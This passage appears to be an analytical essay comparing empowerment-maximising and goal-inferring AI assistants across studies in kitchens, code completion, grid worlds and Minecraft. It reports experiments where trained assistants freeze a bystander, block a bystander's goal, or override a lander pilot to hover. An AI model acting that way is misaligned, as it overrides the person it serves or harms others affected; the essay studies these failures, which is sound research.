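In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the cook put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. These are good results for an assistant that didn't know the cook wanted soup. They provide little evidence about goal inference, though, because the assistant that inferred rewards hardly beat the random one in any kitchen and did far worse in the cramped room. It would have been a better test to use a more capable goal-inferring assistant for comparison, and to run the experiment with real cooks.

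Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the average reward a Boltzmann-rational person earns. The proof assumes that every possible reward function is equally likely, but real tastes are more lopsided. Suppose a woman orders coffee 95% of the time and tea 5%. If an assistant spoils the coffee until she is indifferent between the two, her effective empowerment in that choice rises from 0.29 bits to 1 bit, but she is worse off.

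### Finishing the obvious part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. Its starting point is that the unpredictability of what she types limits how much information it can carry about the finished program. Routine code is predictable, so writing it gives her little influence. The assistant should write that part and stop where she has a decision to make.

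The assistant trained on finished programs cut at random points. For each one, it learned to produce only the longest continuation to which a language model assigned a high enough probability. In simulations where another language model played the programmer, an assistant trained this way more than doubled the share of problems solved, compared with the best alternative.

They also ran a study in which 18 people used both this assistant and an untrained version of the same model that could suggest up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Most participants (78%) said they would rather use the trained assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained version's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant's suggestions were also about half as long, so some of its advantage may come from interrupting less.

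"Obvious" overstates how predictable the assistant's suggestions were in the study. The simulations used a threshold of about 80% for the probability of the whole continuation, but the study used about 6%. A 20-token suggestion passes the 6% threshold if each token is 87% likely given the ones before it.

The assistant has no list of goals, but it does have some information about what programmers want. The language model that estimates likelihood has learned what people usually write next, which reflects what they are usually trying to do. In the terms of the first view, the assistant relies on a default policy, and the study suggests that a good default policy can make an assistant quite helpful.

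### When somebody else is in the room

The work described so far involves one person and one assistant. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. In grids of 25 cells, a simulated user and bystander each walk to goals that keep reappearing in new places, while an assistant moves boxes to help the user. They generated 400 layouts and trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

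| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, or freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows, where the assistant is most capable. The goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise, whereas the empowering assistant assumed the bystander would wander about when it calculated the user's options. The empowering assistant also had failures. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

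Comparing with a random assistant inflates some of these rates. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and neither trained assistant moves it. A random assistant sometimes does, so leaving the box in place counts as reducing the bystander's power, even though the trained assistants took nothing away.

As one remedy, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 layouts, in 106 of which the ordinary empowering assistant disempowered the bystander. That share is far above the rates in the table, so these layouts can't be typical. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward.

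Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse sum would protect bystanders more firmly than an equal-weight sum. Suppose the user and the bystander have 2 bits each, and the assistant can raise the user to 6 bits by taking the bystander down to 0. This would raise the equal-weight sum from 4 bits to 6, so an assistant maximizing that sum would do it. With ξ = 1, the inequality-averse sum would fall from 1 bit to just below 0, so an assistant maximizing it would leave the bystander alone. It would also have a strong reason to free the bystander in the corner, because the inequality-averse sum gives the most weight to whoever has the least.

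The inequality-averse version wouldn't bring the rates in the table to zero, and perhaps it shouldn't. If the user has no power and the bystander has 3 bits, the agent will take one bit from the bystander to give the user one. Yang and colleagues' definition counts that as disempowerment, though most people would call it fair. The user may also question whether the assistant is working for them. And the agent still has to model what each bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues consider difficult even for their simpler sum. Nobody appears to have tested the inequality-averse version with several people. Heitzig and Potham leave experiments to a companion paper.

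### Saving and spending

Another objection concerns how a single person changes over time. In his 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell argues that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with health, knowledge and wealth, so an AI that increases these helps people no matter what they want. He adds that the values that depart most from empowerment are also the most likely to change.

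Readers of the essay replied that an AI that cares only about people's influence would want them to accumulate resources and never spend them. Suppose a woman has $100 and is considering spending it on a good dinner. Keeping the money would leave her more options tomorrow, when the same reasoning would apply again. One reader added that people want fun for its own sake and not as a means to influence, so the AI would not want for them what they want for themselves. On this reply, the values most likely to change also decide what kind of future people get.

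Myers and colleagues give a more serious example. Having a child limits where a couple can travel on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that hinders them from having one for that reason. Heitzig and Potham's agent faces the same objection. Eating the dinner makes one goal certain, but spending the money makes others unachievable.

Du and colleagues found a version of this problem in 2020 with a co-pilot for a simulated lunar lander. When they gave the pilot's empowerment too much weight, the co-pilot overrode the pilot and hovered, since a craft near the ground has fewer places to go. Cannell's defenders can say that the co-pilot looked too few steps ahead. If fuel were limited and the pilot had years of work to do on the surface, landing would be the empowering choice. This is fair, but it makes the assistant's behavior depend on how far ahead it looks. Looking further ahead may stop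 the craft from hovering, but it also means that the woman never has her dinner.

Cannell accepts that pure empowerment favours saving. He suggests either discounting the future about as much as people do, or using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. The second suggestion loses much of empowerment's advantage, because it requires learning what people enjoy now, which empowerment was supposed to avoid.

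*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, warns that systems optimised for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine their long-term empowerment. It recommends that assistants check in with users from time to time and that researchers interview users about how empowered they feel. Both are ways of asking people how they want to weigh the present against the future, because an agent can't work that out from any formula for empowerment.

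### A partner who guesses the house

The most ambitious test of goal inference is *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which sets up an assistance game in Minecraft. The person places and breaks blocks to build a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Both gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier studies of assistance games had used fewer than 20 goals.

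An assistant that gave equal weight to that many goals would be useless. Each position can hold any of ten things, counting air, so a block it placed would be wrong nine times in ten. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their assistant on a collection of houses that people had built, from which it learned that walls tend to continue and roofs tend to be symmetrical. Its neural network predicts what belongs in each position and what the person will do next. During training, the assistant used these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. It built 27% of the house, while a standard learning method that had to learn to predict and act at the same time built at most 7%.

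The assistant also needed a human model to practise with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Some maximise reward, and others imitate five people recorded over 18 sessions. The piKL models, like the Diplomacy agents, combine imitation with planning. The table shows four of these models, and a lower mismatch means better predictions of what people did.

| Human model | Mismatch with people building alone | Share of the house it builds alone in 10 minutes |
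| --- | --- | --- |
| Roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising planner | 6.85 | 100% |
| Clone of people's moves | 1.89 | 41% |
| Clone with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Assistants that had practised with piKL models worked best across the range of simulated partners, and those that had practised with reward-maximisers worked worst. So the second view's most impressive assistant depends on a model of habit, much as the first view would predict. It still needs to know people's goals, because the model of habit only covers how people build whatever they have in mind.

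With a piKL model as the builder, the assistant placed 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried an assistant that acts only when it is confident about the builder's next move, which is close to what Ellis and colleagues do with code. It placed 2% of the house and saved five actions, apparently because few of the builder's moves could be predicted with confidence.

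Sixteen people then built the same house under four conditions, in varying order. They rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an experienced player. With the assistant, they also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. An assistant that gave every house equal weight would have had no reason to remove those blocks.

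This is strong evidence that inferring goals can make an assistant more useful, at least when the goal is a blueprint that the researchers supplied. Because they supplied it, nobody had to decide whether a misplaced window was a mistake or a matter of taste. A direct comparison with an empowering assistant would be more informative, but none of the Myers, Ellis and Laidlaw papers makes one.

### Weighting the goals

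Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course in their 2026 paper, though they haven't tested it. The agent starts out ignorant of a person's goals and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule as it watches her. Each goal then counts towards her power in proportion to its current probability:

I(s) = log₂ Σ P(g) × C(s, g)^ζ

If all the probabilities are equal, this ranks situations exactly as the original formula does.

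Suppose the agent can open only one of two doors for a woman. The first leads to goal A and the second to goals B, C and D, and she can always reach any goal behind an open door. If p is the probability that she wants A, opening the first door scores log₂ p and opening the second scores log₂ (1 − p). If the agent knows nothing about which goal she wants, p is 1/4 and it opens the second door. Once p exceeds 1/2, it opens the first.

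She now takes two steps towards the first door. According to the agent's human model, someone who wants A takes each such step with probability 80%, and someone who wants B, C or D takes it with probability 30%. The first step raises p from 25% to 47%, and the second raises it to 70%, so the agent opens the first door.

But perhaps everybody walks on that side of the corridor by custom, whatever they want. Her steps are then no evidence of her goal, so p should have stayed at 25%. The agent has opened the wrong door three times out of four, while an agent that ignored her steps would have been right three times out of four. A wrong β, a wrong list of the routes open to her, or an unjustified assumption about which of her actions are mistakes could mislead the agent in the same way.

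Heitzig and Potham would control this by adjusting how quickly the agent learns and forgets. A simpler control is a number w between 0 and 1. Each goal's weight is w times its inferred probability plus (1 − w) times an equal share, here 1/4.

| w | Weight on A | Door the agent opens | Right door if the inference is sound | Right door if her steps were only custom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
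| 0 | 25% | Second | 30% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 48% | Second | 30% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 59% | First | 70% | 25% |
| 1 | 70% | First | 70% | 25% |

The mistake about her steps raises the probability of A by 45 percentage points and A's weight by w times 45 points. The mistake does not change what the agent does until w reaches about 0.55, when the agent switches doors. A very low w is not a good compromise either, because if w is a third or less, the agent never opens the first door, even when it is certain that she wants A.

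If she can speak, the agent can do better by committing to open whichever door she names. She can then reach all four goals, which gives her 2 bits under the original formula instead of the 1.58 she gets from the second door alone, and the agent still needs no belief about which goal she wants. Heitzig and Potham expect their agent to make commitments of this kind. This works well for two doors, but someone building a house with such an assistant would have to name the blocks one at a time.
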